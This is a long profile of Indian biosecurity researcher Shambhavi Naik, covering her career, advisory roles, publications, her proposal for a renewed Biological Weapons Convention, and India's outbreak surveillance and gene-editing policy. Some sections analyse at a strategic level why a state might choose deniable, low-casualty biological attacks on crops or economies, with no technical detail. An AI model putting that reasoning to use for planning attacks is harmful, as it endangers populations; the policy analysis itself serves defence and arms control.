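# Shambhavi Naik on biosecurity, biotechnology and AI in India

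## Shambhavi Naik's career and field of work

Shambhavi Naik is an Indian cancer biologist who moved from laboratory research to public policy. She chairs the Advanced Biology programme at the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru. Her main subject is biosecurity, the protection of people, animals and crops from harmful biological agents, whether they spread naturally, by accident or on purpose. She also writes on gene editing, India's biotechnology industry and, since 2025, AI in health care. Her proposals include a new treaty on biological weapons and rules for genetically engineered insects.

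Her views matter in Indian science policy partly because a parliamentary committee, a government department and several international bodies have asked for them. They also matter because the government wants a larger bioeconomy, the part of the economy that rests on biological resources and biotechnology, and must also decide which modified organisms to approve and how closely to supervise the laboratories that make them. According to the Takshashila Institution's *Advanced Biology Programme* page, the bioeconomy makes up 2.6 per cent of India's GDP and has to double that share by 2030. Naik argues for both growth and safeguards, often in the same paper, though the two aims sometimes conflict.

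### From cancer biology to policy

Naik earned a PhD in cancer biology at the University of Leicester in Britain. She then spent more than three years as a postdoctoral fellow in Bengaluru, at the National Centre for Biological Sciences (NCBS) and the Institute for Stem Cell Science and Regenerative Medicine (inStem), according to her Takshashila Institution biography.

Few Indian scientists made the move she wanted to make next, and she had trouble finding anyone to advise her. She told the journal *Nature* that some of her mentors said she should stay in academia if she really wanted to affect science policy in India. "It was almost as if I was betraying academia by leaving," she recalled, in remarks that the institution reprinted under the title *Shambhavi Naik quoted in the Nature on industry to academia transition*. She also discussed on a Nature Careers podcast why Indian universities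 pass over talented graduates for faculty posts if those graduates have built their careers in India instead of going abroad. The institution announced that appearance in *Shambhavi Naik appeared in the Nature Careers podcast*.

She trained in public policy at Takshashila, through its Post Graduate Programme, which now runs for 48 weeks. An early staff profile on the Takshashila Institution's teaching site, titled *Shambhavi Naik*, lists her as a research fellow in technology and policy and as chairperson of health and life sciences policy. By October 2018 she was writing newspaper columns on a bill to regulate DNA technology.

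Naik's laboratory training in cancer biology is directly relevant to gene editing and to questions about what a laboratory can and cannot do. It is much less relevant to treaty law, public finance or software regulation, so her proposals in those areas depend on the strength of their arguments.

### The Takshashila Institution

Nitin Pai and Narayan Ramachandran founded Takshashila in 2010, according to *The Takshashila Institution*, its entry on the donations website Give. Pai is still its director. The non-profit combines policy research with teaching and claims about 10,000 alumni. The directory On Think Tanks, in its entry *Takshashila Institution*, classes it as a "boundary" organisation, meaning it has some features of a think tank without being a traditional one. The directory counted 45 staff in 2025, up from 19 in 2019 and close to the Indian average of 44.

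The Takshashila Institution gets its money from several sources. *Pay It Forward*, its appeal to former students, says that tuition fees do not cover its full costs and asks alumni to donate annually for five years. Rohini Nilekani Philanthropies' *The Takshashila Institution* entry lists it as a current partner, and Give mentions support from the Infosys Foundation for its library. Individual projects can also have their own funding. Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade gave Naik and collaborators at the Australian National University (ANU) a grant to study the ethical use of synthetic biology, the design and building of biological parts or organisms for a purpose. The alumni appeal says the institution does not tailor research to a donor's preferences, but it gives no breakdown of income, so it does not show how much Takshashila depends on any one source.

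The code of conduct in the Takshashila Institution's *Welcome to Takshashila* commits everyone there to "maintain independence and put India's national interest first". When Naik recommends a biotechnology investment or international cooperation, she openly includes the benefit to India in her argument, and another country's government might weigh the same evidence differently.

Takshashila publishes discussion documents, policy briefs, comments on draft laws and budgets, newsletters, podcasts and books. It also publishes a peer-reviewed journal, the *Indian Public Policy Review*, every two months. Naik has published articles in the journal, but most of her work consists of briefs, working papers and newspaper columns, which do not usually go through journal peer review.

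Published profiles give different versions of Naik's current title. The International Science Council's *Dr. Shambhavi Naik* profile, from September 2024, and ANU National Security College's *Dr Shambhavi Naik* page list her as both head of research and chairperson of the Advanced Biology programme. Takshashila Institution's *Team Takshashila* still listed her as "Head of Research" in June 2026. Her biography on the institution's site gives only the chair, as did the programme's page in early December 2026. "Chairperson of the Advanced Biology programme" is therefore the safest description. It is less clear whether she has given up the other post. The University of Kent's *Dr Shambhavi Naik* profile omitted it in July 2024, two months before the International Science Council included it, so its absence from a biography proves little. She is also a consultant with InKlude Labs and an affiliated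 researcher at Kent's Centre for Global Science and Epistemic Justice.

### The terms of her field

Biosafety, which people often confuse with biosecurity, is narrower. It means the laboratory practices that prevent accidental infection or release. A technician's infection from a carelessly handled sample is a biosafety failure, whereas the theft of that sample to hurt people is a biosecurity failure. Small administrative matters can undermine biosafety. The Carnegie Endowment (2020) interviewed scientists in India who complained about the country's sudden ban on plastic in 2018, which made it hard for laboratories to use the heat-resistant bags in which they sterilise waste before disposal.

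Much of the difficulty in biosecurity comes from dual-use knowledge and tools, which can be used for both good and harm. Research on how a virus spreads can help a vaccine developer and, in principle, an attacker. Banning dangerous knowledge would therefore also ban a good deal of medicine.

Naik has cautioned against overstating how new this danger is. At a US National Academies workshop, she joined a discussion about the misuse of "omics" data, the large datasets that describe an organism's genes, proteins and other molecules. She pointed out that potential weapons such as anthrax and the Ebola virus already exist and need no engineering, so worries about the data should be seen in that context. She is right about the existing danger, but her point does not rule out that new tools add to it, and others put more weight on threats that may emerge. NTI's *Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025),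 a paper written for a biosecurity competition, argues that emerging technologies are outpacing the legal definition of a biological weapon and leaving an "accountability vacuum".

That definition comes from the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, which it defines as pathogens or toxins for hostile use and the equipment to deliver them. The ban depends on purpose and quantity, so a member may keep as much of a dangerous microbe as it needs to develop a vaccine, but may not keep any as a weapon. Because the same microbe can serve either purpose, the treaty's central rule has to account for dual use.

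Gene editing uses tools such as CRISPR to make chosen changes at targeted locations in an organism's DNA. Earlier genetic engineering usually added a gene with little control over where it landed. The main example in India is Bt cotton, which scientists engineered to resist the bollworm, a major cotton pest. Bt cotton made up more than 96 per cent of the cotton under cultivation in India in 2024, according to PRS Legislative Research, an Indian organisation that briefs legislators. Gene editing is more precise and may leave no foreign DNA behind, which raises the question of whether rules written for earlier genetically engineered organisms should apply to gene-edited ones.

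### Advisory roles

Naik's advisory work is partly in India and partly abroad. Her profiles list her memberships and participation but do not attribute any particular clause, recommendation or decision to her, so her committee seats are better evidence of access than of influence.

Two of the roles brought her into Indian lawmaking and regulation. She sat on the drafting committee for India's risk assessment of genetically modified crops, which the government's Department of Biotechnology piloted. Risk assessment here means judging, before farmers grow a modified plant widely, whether it could harm human health, other species or the environment. Naik (2023), in *The problem with India's new guidelines on genetically modified insects*, described the department as also being the government's main promoter of biotechnology. It therefore has an interest in the industry's growth as well as its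 safety.

She also worked with the science and technology committee of the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, on a bill about DNA profiling, which police use to match biological traces from a crime scene to a person. Such committees examine bills, take evidence and recommend changes, but do not enact laws. Takshashila describes her task as helping to strengthen the bill, and its programme page lists a deposition on it. Her columns from the period were blunter. In October 2018 she urged the government to raise public awareness first, and her February 2019 column for the news site *Firstpost* had a headline calling the bill "designed to fail". The profiles do not specify which of her criticisms the committee accepted.

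According to Takshashila's biography, Naik took part in developing the World Health Organization's guidelines on the governance of gene editing, which governments do not have to follow. The biography does not include a date or describe her role.

Naik served on the committee that organised a National Academies series of meetings on cooperation in biotechnology between the United States and India. The academies are private, non-profit bodies that advise the United States on science. Their project grew out of the initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET), a partnership that Prime Minister Narendra Modi and President Joe Biden announced in 2022. Takshashila Institution's *Indian Bioeconomy Needs an iCET Booster* criticised the two governments for naming biotechnology as an area for cooperation and then announcing nothing in it. The academies and the Indian National Science Academy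 set out to fill the gap with two virtual workshops and a meeting in New Delhi in September 2024. According to the National Academies' *U.S.-India Biotechnology Cooperation* (2024), participants were to identify short-, medium- and long-term opportunities in fields from genomics to biomanufacturing, and to discuss how the two countries might align their regulations. At one of the virtual workshops, Naik gave the framing remarks for the session on obstacles to cooperation. The project produced a discussion and a published record of it, which neither government has to act on.

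Her main appointment on biological weapons is to an expert group of the International Science Council, a non-governmental organisation whose members include national science academies and international scientific unions. The council formed the group to offer scientific advice on strengthening the BWC, and Takshashila announced her place on it in *Shambhavi Naik selected for the International Science Council Expert Group*. The group can inform negotiations on the treaty but has no vote in them, because only member states can change the treaty. According to the council's profile of her, she has also attended several disarmament conferences and taken part in biosecurity dialogues between India and the United States.

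Think20 is the network through which think tanks send ideas to the G20, the group of major economies. During India's G20 presidency, Naik co-chaired its task force on the Sustainable Development Goals, the United Nations' targets for reducing poverty, disease and environmental damage by 2030. According to Kent's profile, the work involved reviewing ideas, consulting experts and compiling recommendations for the summit. In June and July 2023, Takshashila posted four Think20 briefs that named her as an author, on malnutrition, medical stockpiles, outbreak response teams and a scientific expert group for the BWC.

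### Publications since 2019

Naik's topics have changed with the policy agenda. She focused on the DNA bill in 2018 and 2019, then turned to gene editing. *GM Mustard Offers a Chance to Relook at India’s Gene Editing Governance* (Upadhyaya, 2022), a brief to which she contributed, already includes five of her pieces on editing and related techniques in its reading list. In 2023 the G20 presidency led her towards global health and disarmament, and from 2024 she spent more time on the growth of the bioeconomy. She has also returned to some themes, such as genetically modified insects. She criticised India's guidelines on them in *The Hindu* in 2023 and published a full paper on regulating them in November 2026.

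Many of the papers have co-authors, most often Naik's Takshashila colleague Saurabh Todi, and the arguments in those papers are joint work. The selection below relies mainly on the Takshashila Institution's *Research* archive and programme page. Dates from June 2023 onward are when the institution posted each paper.

| Date | Publication | Subject and co-authors |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | *DNA bill is designed to fail* | Column on the DNA profiling bill |
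| November 2019 | *DNA Technology Bill: Why the Standing Committee Has Its Work Cut Out* | Article on the same bill, with Murali Neelakantan |
| By November 2022 | *Governing Gene Editing: An Analytical Framework* | With Anirudh Kanisetti, Ajay Patri and Madhav Chandavarkar |
| June 2023 | *BWC Scientific Experts Group to Combat Biological Threats* | Think20 brief, with Saurabh Todi |
| June 2023 | *India's Biotechnology Ecosystem: A SWOT Analysis* | Strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats of the sector |
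| December 2023 | *Wastewater Surveillance for Disease Epidemiology* | Journal article on tracking disease through sewage, with Shyamala T and Varsha Shridhar |
| March 2024 | *Strategies for Reaching a $300 Billion Indian Bioeconomy by 2030* | With Abhed Manocha, Roshan Valiathan and Dhritiman Borkakoti |
| September 2024 | *Ethical Frameworks for Deployment of Synthetic Biology in the Indo-Pacific* | With Todi and three co-authors |
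| January 2025 | *A Framework for Governing Emerging Technologies* | With Bharath Reddy |
| May 2025 | *A Framework for the Governance of AI in Healthcare for India* | With Reddy |
| August 2025 | *Conceptual Frameworks for Assessing Brain-Computer Interfaces* | Devices that link the brain to a computer |
| December 2025 | *Bio-Plastics* | Plastics as an opening for Indian biomanufacturing, with Todi |
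| August 2026 | *Towards India's US$ 2.6 Trillion Bioeconomy by 2047* | With five Takshashila colleagues |
| November 2026 | *Regulating Genetically Engineered Insects in India* | Sole author |

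## Biological weapons and the case for a new treaty

States had practical as well as moral reasons for giving up biological weapons. A released germ can infect the side that released it, takes days to act and spreads unpredictably. In *Assessing Measures for India to Tackle Biowarfare Threats* (2019), Naik argued that gene editing was removing those practical reasons. Her case for a new treaty grew out of that claim, although she revised parts of it over the next four years.

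### More selective and harder to trace

Naik uses "selective" to mean that an attacker could choose who or what to harm. A state might protect its own forces in advance against a disease it meant to spread. It might target an enemy's crops or livestock or, in a more distant future, a single ethnic group or person. Attackers would also become harder to trace. Pathogens constantly change genetically in nature, and she expects newer editing tools to leave fewer signs than older methods did, so investigators may not be able to tell a deliberate change from a natural one. She made the same argument to specialists in *Biological Weapons* (2019) and to newspaper readers in *Advanced gene editing may mutate into WMDs* (2019).

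The Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank in New Delhi, later published two near-identical versions of her threat analysis: a book chapter, *Gene Editing and the Need to Reevaluate Bioweapons*, and a brief, *Reevaluating Bioweapons Amid Global Political Fragility* (Naik, 2023). In the brief, Naik added that climate change could hide sabotage, because pests are already turning up in new places and harvests are already erratic. She also argued that if the world could not settle the origin of COVID-19, it might never identify a well-designed attack. The World Health Organization (WHO) began its first investigation into the origin of the virus only after its member states passed a motion in May 2020, and critics accused later investigators of conflicts of interest.

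Naik calls her own scenario of an ethnic weapon hypothetical and thinks it more plausible that an attacker would develop a disease along with a vaccine for its own people. In 2019 she wrote that the expertise for gene editing was easy to obtain. By 2023 she accepted that building a weapon with gene editing still takes skill and infrastructure, and she opposed banning the technology because she considered the risk low compared with the medical and agricultural benefits. Her later view of the difficulty fits the record better. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked Tokyo with sarin gas, tried biological weapons first and failed.

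Her 2019 ranking of threats to India needs similar caution. She scored countries on distance, travel links, past conflict and weapons, and their standing under the BWC, and concluded that China and Pakistan were the main concerns. Those factors measure opportunity and hostility, which are not evidence of a weapons programme. In *Biological Weapons*, Naik also repeated an allegation that as many as 12 member states had such programmes. Her source was a 2002 article, and the list still included Iraq and Libya.

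### What an attacker would gain

In *The New Bioweapons Peril* (2022), Naik and Aditya Ramanathan, then an associate fellow at Takshashila, moved from what technology allows to what an attacker would want. They proposed that a state would weigh attribution, effectiveness and downsides.

Attribution means establishing who was responsible for an attack. Naik and Ramanathan began with a study of terrorism by Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who found that investigators had identified the perpetrators of 42 per cent of 18,328 attacks between 1998 and 2008. For attacks that killed ten or more people in NATO countries, Australia, Japan or Israel, they had identified the perpetrators in 36 out of 37 cases. A biological attack destroys no buildings, so camera footage and witnesses survive, and intelligence services may catch the agents beforehand. But symptoms appear late and the disease may look natural,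 which makes the attacker harder to identify. The terrorism figures suggest that a state which kills many people in a capable country will probably be found out. They are much less reassuring about an attack that kills nobody, which is the kind Naik and Ramanathan expect a cautious state to choose.

They doubted that biological agents make good tactical weapons, meaning weapons for a particular military operation, because the delay before people fall ill and the danger to the attacker's own side make the timing too uncertain. They worried more about strategic use, since an outbreak could disrupt an economy, lower morale and divert money and staff from other priorities. But a deadly disease with obvious symptoms is easier to contain, while a mild one that spreads easily may reach the attacker's own population or its allies.

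The downsides for an attacker depend on the chance of being identified and on what would follow. The first state to mount a significant attack would break a norm nearly a century old, and others might punish it severely to restore that norm. A state could instead gradually weaken the norm with small attacks that it can deny. Non-state groups vary more. An apocalyptic cult may welcome the blame and want as many deaths as possible. Separatists usually want other countries to recognise them, so they have reason to follow the laws of war.

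The paper uses this to build five scenarios: assassination with toxins, mass-casualty terrorism, use in a civil war or siege, low-casualty attacks on another state, and a last act by a regime facing destruction. The fourth matters most for India because India's nuclear weapons do little to prevent such attacks. President Richard Nixon justified giving up American bioweapons in 1970 by saying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." India promises not to use nuclear weapons first, but its 2003 doctrine makes an exception for "major" biological or chemical attacks.

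A threat deters only if the attacker believes it. If a biological attack ruined a harvest but killed no one, few governments would expect India to answer with a nuclear strike, particularly against a nuclear-armed country, and India might not know whom to strike. Naik and Ramanathan therefore expect the victim to fall back on sanctions or cyberattacks. Sanctions work only if many countries join them, which requires a strong shared norm against bioweapons. Shruti Sharma, then at Carnegie India, also gave priority to the norm in *Biotechnology and the Return of Biological Warfare* (2024), arguing for strengthening the expectation that countries will use biotechnology only in harmless ways.

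### From targeted weapon to economic disruption

The 2022 paper is in tension with Naik's earlier work. In 2019 she wrote that technology had turned the bioweapon from a weapon of mass destruction into a "covert targeted weapon of tactical importance". In the 2022 paper, she and Ramanathan wrote that bioweapons were generally poor tactical tools and stressed economic and social disruption instead.

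Part of the change is in the meaning of "tactical". In 2019 Naik mainly meant sabotage and the killing of selected people, which she suggested a government might prefer to open war. In 2022 she meant military operations that depend on timing. The emphasis on farming was not new, since the 2019 paper had already suggested that an attack on Indian agriculture could do more damage than one on human health. She also kept writing about targeted weapons, which took up much of her 2023 brief. The 2022 version is still the most convincing of the three because in it Naik considers whether the attacker would gain anything. Khotcholava (2026), at the United Nations' disarmament research institute, shared its concern with economic targets, and in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* counted agriculture and materiel (military equipment and supplies) among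 the targets that the treaty must now cover.

All five scenarios are based on reasoning, not projected from a series of past attacks. Naik and Ramanathan found no proven cross-border attack with a biological agent, excluding toxins, since 1945. Each known case happened within a single country. Followers of the guru Rajneesh infected 751 people with *Salmonella* in Oregon in 1984, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, and the white-minority government of Rhodesia probably used anthrax against cattle.

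How far the threat has grown depends partly on why states have refrained from biological attacks. In 2019 Naik suggested that the BWC might deserve little credit, because the weapons were unreliable anyway. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the treaty's meetings for two decades, gives it a major part of the credit in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The absence of attacks is consistent with both explanations. If Naik is right, better technology removes the main restraint, whereas Guthrie's explanation implies that the restraint may last, provided that states keep the treaty in good order.

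### The weaknesses of the present treaty

Naik's main criticism of the BWC is that it has no verification, meaning inspections or other checks on whether members comply. Members only declare that they do. The Soviet Union joined and went on running the world's largest bioweapons programme, and in 1979 an anthrax leak from one of its facilities killed at least 60 people. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action. In 2023 Naik described this as the only way to start an investigation, but the UN Secretary-General has a separate mechanism for investigating alleged use. That mechanism is itself disputed. Russia and 17 other governments asked for a review of it in October 2026, according to *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet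 Sputnik.

Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty also has no permanent scientific board to follow new technology. It still had none on 7 December 2026, when Secretary-General António Guterres listed this and the lack of any way to verify compliance among the treaty's gaps, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

Members are supposed to exchange information each year on vaccine plants, biodefence programmes and unusual outbreaks. Her figures on these voluntary declarations cover 1987 to 1995, when only 70 of the 139 members at the time filed anything and 11 took part every year. Participation has since improved, though *BWC confidence building measures*, a study of the system, found that no more than half of the members filed in any year before 2021. CBW Events (2025) reported that in August 2025 the head of the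 treaty's support unit described a rising trend, especially among countries filing for the first time. Membership has also grown since 2019, when Naik counted 15 states outside the treaty. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) puts the number at eight.

Naik's best-known comparison is between the three people in the BWC's support unit and the roughly 500 who work for the chemical weapons treaty. The figure of three comes from a 2019 report, and she was still using it in 2023, so it predates the pandemic and may be out of date. The comparison also counts one weakness twice, because the chemical treaty needs a large staff partly to carry out inspections, which the BWC does not have. More money alone would not fix that. Naik and Ramanathan cite a 2018 meeting of 42 policy and technical experts at Wilton Park, an agency of the British Foreign Office, where fewer than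 15 per cent thought greater resources alone would be enough.

### The proposed treaty

Naik and Ramanathan want a renewed treaty to slow the spread of dangerous agents and techniques, detect and contain outbreaks, and identify and punish attackers.

The proposed treaty centres on a board of scientists and clinicians from member countries, along with representatives of the WHO and the Global Health Security Agenda, a partnership of countries on outbreak preparedness. The board would report regularly on new technologies and could invite other organisations to investigate outbreaks or laboratory leaks, even in countries outside the treaty. However, an invitation would not give investigators a right of entry, and a treaty cannot oblige non-members to admit them.

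The board would also maintain a risk index that rates each combination of technology and agent by its likely product. Rating technologies alone would group the many harmless uses of gene editing with the dangerous ones, and rating agents alone would not distinguish storing an influenza sample from altering it. In Naik and Ramanathan's index, gene editing in influenza rates high and requires stricter precautions because it could produce a dangerous pathogen. Routine culture of *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium, rates low as long as staff follow normal biosafety practice.

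The principle is sound, but the example changes both the agent and the technology, so it cannot show how much each contributes. Comparing edited influenza with edited *E. coli* would have been a better test. The authors give no scale or weights. They want the ranking of diseases to account for health care and living standards, and they point out that pandemic influenza could be disastrous in India, while American discussion concentrates on Ebola and anthrax. The same work could then be rated differently in two countries, which is hard to fit into a single international list.

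Laboratory standards would follow from the index. A "common minimum programme" would cover ethics courses, the handling of materials, protective equipment and safe disposal, and each institution would have a unit to enforce it. Existing accreditation is too expensive for small companies in poorer countries, so the requirements would rise with the scale and risk of the work. Research on gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population over generations, would face more scrutiny than somatic editing, which changes a patient's body cells but is not passed on to children. Governments could add their own rules.

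For outbreaks, the treaty would create a database of disease patterns and a repository of natural pathogens, with a record of how they change over time. Investigators could then compare a suspicious strain with its natural relatives. A significant change in the pattern, "say affecting more than 1000 individuals over a period of 3 months", would be reported to the member countries for a joint health response. Countries would also agree on a time limit for detecting an unusual outbreak (the proposed limit is 72 hours) and help one another build the laboratories and tests needed to meet it.

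Both numbers are illustrations, and the first needs more work. A thousand extra cases of seasonal influenza would mean little in a country of India's size, while a handful of smallpox cases would be a global emergency because the disease no longer exists in nature. A count of sick people would also miss an assassination or an attack on crops, two of the uses the authors foresee. The 72-hour target is more useful because it also applies to natural outbreaks, although India would need far better disease surveillance to meet it.

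The BWC sets no penalties for developing biological weapons or neglecting biosafety. The new treaty would define penalties for states and non-state groups, and its members would respond to terrorism together instead of leaving responsibility with the country where it happened.

By 2023 Naik was also pursuing a smaller reform. In *BWC Scientific Experts Group to Combat Biological Threats*, Todi and Naik (2023) asked the G20 to support a board within the existing BWC, modelled on the chemical treaty's 25-member advisory board. They added permanent seats for experts from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Organisation for Animal Health, since a threat can start in crops or livestock. They kept the technology list and laboratory standards but left out the penalties.

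### Penalties without inspections

Naik's position on verification has always rested more on political feasibility than on merit. In 2019 she called it a "political non-starter" and proposed cooperation on vaccines and compulsory declarations instead. The 2022 paper replaces inspections with the scientific board, then concedes that penalties are hard to enforce without mandatory verification and might reach only overt cases, such as toxins or visibly engineered agents. This is the most serious flaw in the design, because the penalties would miss deniable attacks, which the paper considers the most likely kind.

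Her older idea of compulsory declarations avoids part of the problem, because members can see when a country has failed to file and could penalise it without an inspection. They still could not tell whether a declaration was true.

The United States has long argued against inspections. In 1991 Ronald Lehman, the head of its arms control agency, argued that biological facilities are dual-use and have no distinctive features to reveal a weapons programme. He said that inspections mild enough to be acceptable would miss secret sites and create false confidence, while intrusive ones would expose biodefence work and company secrets to foreign spies. Biology partly supports his argument. Chemical inspectors can check whether the quantities in a plant fit its stated purpose, but a tiny sample of a microbe can grow into a large stock, so quantity is weak evidence of intent.

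Many governments wanted to go ahead with verification anyway. An expert group set up in 1991 examined 21 possible measures, including compulsory declarations, random visits and investigations of suspect sites, and negotiators spent years on a binding protocol. The European Union repeated its demand for verification in 1999. The United States rejected the protocol in 2001. Because the talks ran by consensus, they stopped even though several delegations wanted to continue, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting of States* (2025). China called for new negotiations in 2021, and India did so again in 2022.

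Supporters can accept much of Lehman's argument and still want inspections. A visit that doesn't prove innocence is still useful if it makes cheating harder by forcing a violator to hide more and involve fewer people. The Soviet case shows what a state could do without visits, but not that inspectors would have found the programme. Nobody has tested a full inspection system for biology.

### The talks in 2025 and 2026

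In 2022 the treaty's members set up a working group to strengthen it, and verification returned to the agenda for the first time in two decades. The group had 60 days of negotiation over four years. It missed its target of a final report in December 2025, when states had agreed on about half of the draft. The share reached 75 per cent in February 2026, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026), and 93.5 per cent by the end of August, counting text that delegates had accepted only informally. All the agreed text is provisional, because no state has to stand by it if the whole report fails.

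Naik's proposed scientific board has fared better than her other proposals. The chair based his proposal for a science mechanism on the chemical treaty's advisory board, as CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025) reported. Naik had recommended the same model since 2019. In August 2026 delegates agreed that the mechanism would report to members every year. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) also singled out this part of the talks for its progress. The mechanism would give advice, whereas Naik's board would also set laboratory standards and bring in outbreak investigators.

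Verification is much further behind. The draft would create another working group to discuss it but would not authorise any inspections. States disagree on whether every measure must be legally binding or some could be voluntary. In August the United States questioned the words "legally-binding", and India asked that any arrangement apply equally to all members. By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed on most of the topics for the future discussions.

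The need for consensus remains the main obstacle. Guthrie found that most delegations broadly favoured the package and named Iran and Russia as the two that had objected in recent sessions. Other disputes divide countries along different lines, especially the one over when a country may refuse to export biological materials and equipment. A new treaty among willing countries, as Naik and Ramanathan propose, would avoid the veto, but the states that others most suspect could decline to join.

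The last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, and delegates had five days to finish. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported that Guterres urged delegates to reach consensus that week, so that the treaty's review conference could adopt the recommendations in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding".

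## Outbreak detection, gene-editing rules and biotechnology investment in India

Most of Naik's domestic recommendations for India do not depend on a new treaty. In her chapter for the Observer Research Foundation, she argues that once a biological threat appears, its origin is "a secondary question", because the government has to find it early and limit its spread whether it came from nature or from an attacker. She therefore counts ordinary public services as defences: a surveillance hub to spot threats, universal health care to test and treat people, and Indian laboratories that can study a new pathogen and design a vaccine. To prevent accidents and leaks, she also wants a national policy on biological supply chains, access to reagents and the ethical training of researchers.

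The argument is strongest for the first days of an outbreak, when doctors have to treat patients before anyone can know where the disease came from. It also makes the spending easier to justify, because natural epidemics are far more common than attacks. The origin matters more later, because an attacker can strike again and the penalties that Naik and Ramanathan want depend on attribution. Health care also can't help a diseased rice crop, although Naik would put agricultural experts in the surveillance hub.

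### COVID-19 and a national epidemic intelligence service

Naik mainly criticised India's early response to COVID-19 for relying on other people's information. In *A National Epidemic Intelligence Service (NEIS) for India*, Gowaikar and Naik (2021) wrote that India got its information from the WHO, which depended on what affected countries chose to report. India closed international travel late because data on the virus's spread and on asymptomatic infection emerged slowly. Gowaikar and Naik did not estimate how many cases an earlier closure would have prevented. Naik later wrote that the second wave showed how ill-prepared the health system was. That wave spread inside India, so better intelligence from abroad would have done little to stop it.

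As a remedy, they proposed a new service within the health ministry that would use software to scan news and social media in many languages for signs of unusual disease, as Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network does. India already had a small unit of this kind in its Integrated Disease Surveillance Programme (IDSP), the national system for reporting outbreaks. The unit picked up 2,925 health alerts between July 2008 and September 2014. The new service would also receive data from Indian clinics and laboratories through the IDSP, and assessments of each country's health system from the WHO and other governments.

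A team of epidemiologists, statisticians, public health officials and strategic analysts would then judge each threat by its nature, its distance from India, its chance of entering the country and how openly the affected country was sharing information. If the pathogen looked new, field officers would collect samples from patients, soil, water or sewage for analysis, sometimes at Indian laboratories abroad.

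The service would alert health or agricultural authorities to take protective measures, the home ministry if internal security were at risk, and the WHO. It would not close airports or order quarantines itself.

Canada's network is an awkward model, because it missed COVID-19. Gowaikar and Naik blamed the Canadian government for shifting its priorities to domestic health, but they did not explain how an Indian service would avoid a similar shift. Sampling abroad is even harder, because Indian officers would need the goodwill of host countries to work openly, and Gowaikar and Naik criticised the WHO for depending on that same goodwill. They also suggested recruiting some of the officers from India's intelligence services, which would make host governments less likely to admit them.

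Their domestic proposals are more practical. In 2021 government facilities in 97 per cent of districts could report to the IDSP, but private hospitals, the armed forces' medical corps and some government laboratories did not. Naik discussed the IDSP again in remarks reprinted in the Takshashila Institution's *Shambhavi Naik qouted in The Wire on what India should have learnt*. She asked for faster molecular tests, digital scanning of public information and trained staff, and warned that all of it "will cost money".

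India has since built something close to the collection stage of her design. In November 2025, officials at the National Centre for Disease Control announced that they would use AI and real-time data to detect outbreaks sooner, according to Lokmat Times' *India to deploy AI, real-time data analytics to boost disease surveillance* (2025). The centre's director, Ranjan Das, told The Tribune that the aim was to bring all disease reporting into a single system, the Integrated Health Information Platform. According to slides from ICTS, a research institute in Bengaluru, the platform combines weekly clinic reports with signals from social media, local news and communities, including clusters of unexplained deaths. Those signals are useful whatever the cause of an outbreak, which is necessary for Naik's argument. They are better suited to finding outbreaks in India than abroad, though her proposal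 put foreign outbreaks first.

India also has an Epidemic Intelligence Service, which trains doctors in field epidemiology and does not gather intelligence. Gowaikar and Naik wanted its graduates to be recruited as analysts. They dated its launch to 2017, whereas the National Centre for Disease Control dates it to 2012.

### Sewage, stockpiles and public trust

Testing sewage for genetic material from pathogens can show how much disease is present in a community without testing individuals. Naik, Shyamala T and Shridhar (2023), in *Wastewater Surveillance for Disease Epidemiology*, pointed out that Indian research institutes, companies and civil society groups had used the method during the pandemic, but that India had no national policy to connect their work. In a newspaper column, Naik and Shridhar argued that the success of wastewater surveillance would depend on institutions sharing data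 quickly and paying for the surveillance over the long term.

Evidence from the northern district of Prayagraj supports their optimism. In *How Prayagraj is leveraging wastewater surveillance to prevent another pandemic*, Agrawal and Siva (2023) found that results from sewage treatment plants correlated with COVID-19 test results two weeks later. Two weeks' warning would give a health department time to prepare beds and tests. But the method misses homes without a sewer connection, and a laboratory that tests only for listed viruses may overlook a new one.

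The government has moved towards a national wastewater surveillance programme. In August 2025 the Indian Council of Medical Research announced that it would monitor ten viruses in 50 cities within six months, up from five cities, according to Chronicle India's *Wastewater Surveillance*. Bengaluru already has a working system, but TIGS (2026), a genetics institute there, still described making it a routine part of public health as the next step. Naik and her co-authors had identified this gap three years earlier.

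Naik, Todi and Harshit Kukreja proposed a "global yet distributed" network of medical stockpiles in a Think20 brief. Spreading them across countries makes sense because governments keep scarce goods at home in a crisis, as India did when it restricted vaccine exports during the pandemic.

Supplies are of limited use if people do not trust them. Naik and Todi argued for openness in *Need for Transparent Public Health Communication*, and Naik's clearest example is Covaxin, the COVID-19 vaccine that Bharat Biotech developed in India with government involvement. In *India's Biotechnology Ecosystem*, Naik (2023) welcomed the independence it gave India from foreign developers but criticised the opaque approval process. In *Biotechnology through a Samaj-Sarkaar-Bazaar lens*, Naik (2025) added that regulators had approved it without making the clinical trial data public, and noted allegations that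 trial participants did not know their rights or the risks. She thought the damage to public trust might outlast the pandemic.

### Gene editing without a ban

Naik treats gene-editing research as part of India's defences. In her Observer Research Foundation chapter, she wrote that if a new disease were destroying the country's rice, gene editing might quickly provide a way to protect the plants, but only if India already had the expertise and equipment. She therefore wants more public money for this research. In medicine, India launched its first home-grown CRISPR therapy, BIRSA 101, for sickle cell disease in November 2025. Naik discussed the therapy in All Things Policy's *BIRSA101 and The Future Of Gene Therapy In India*.

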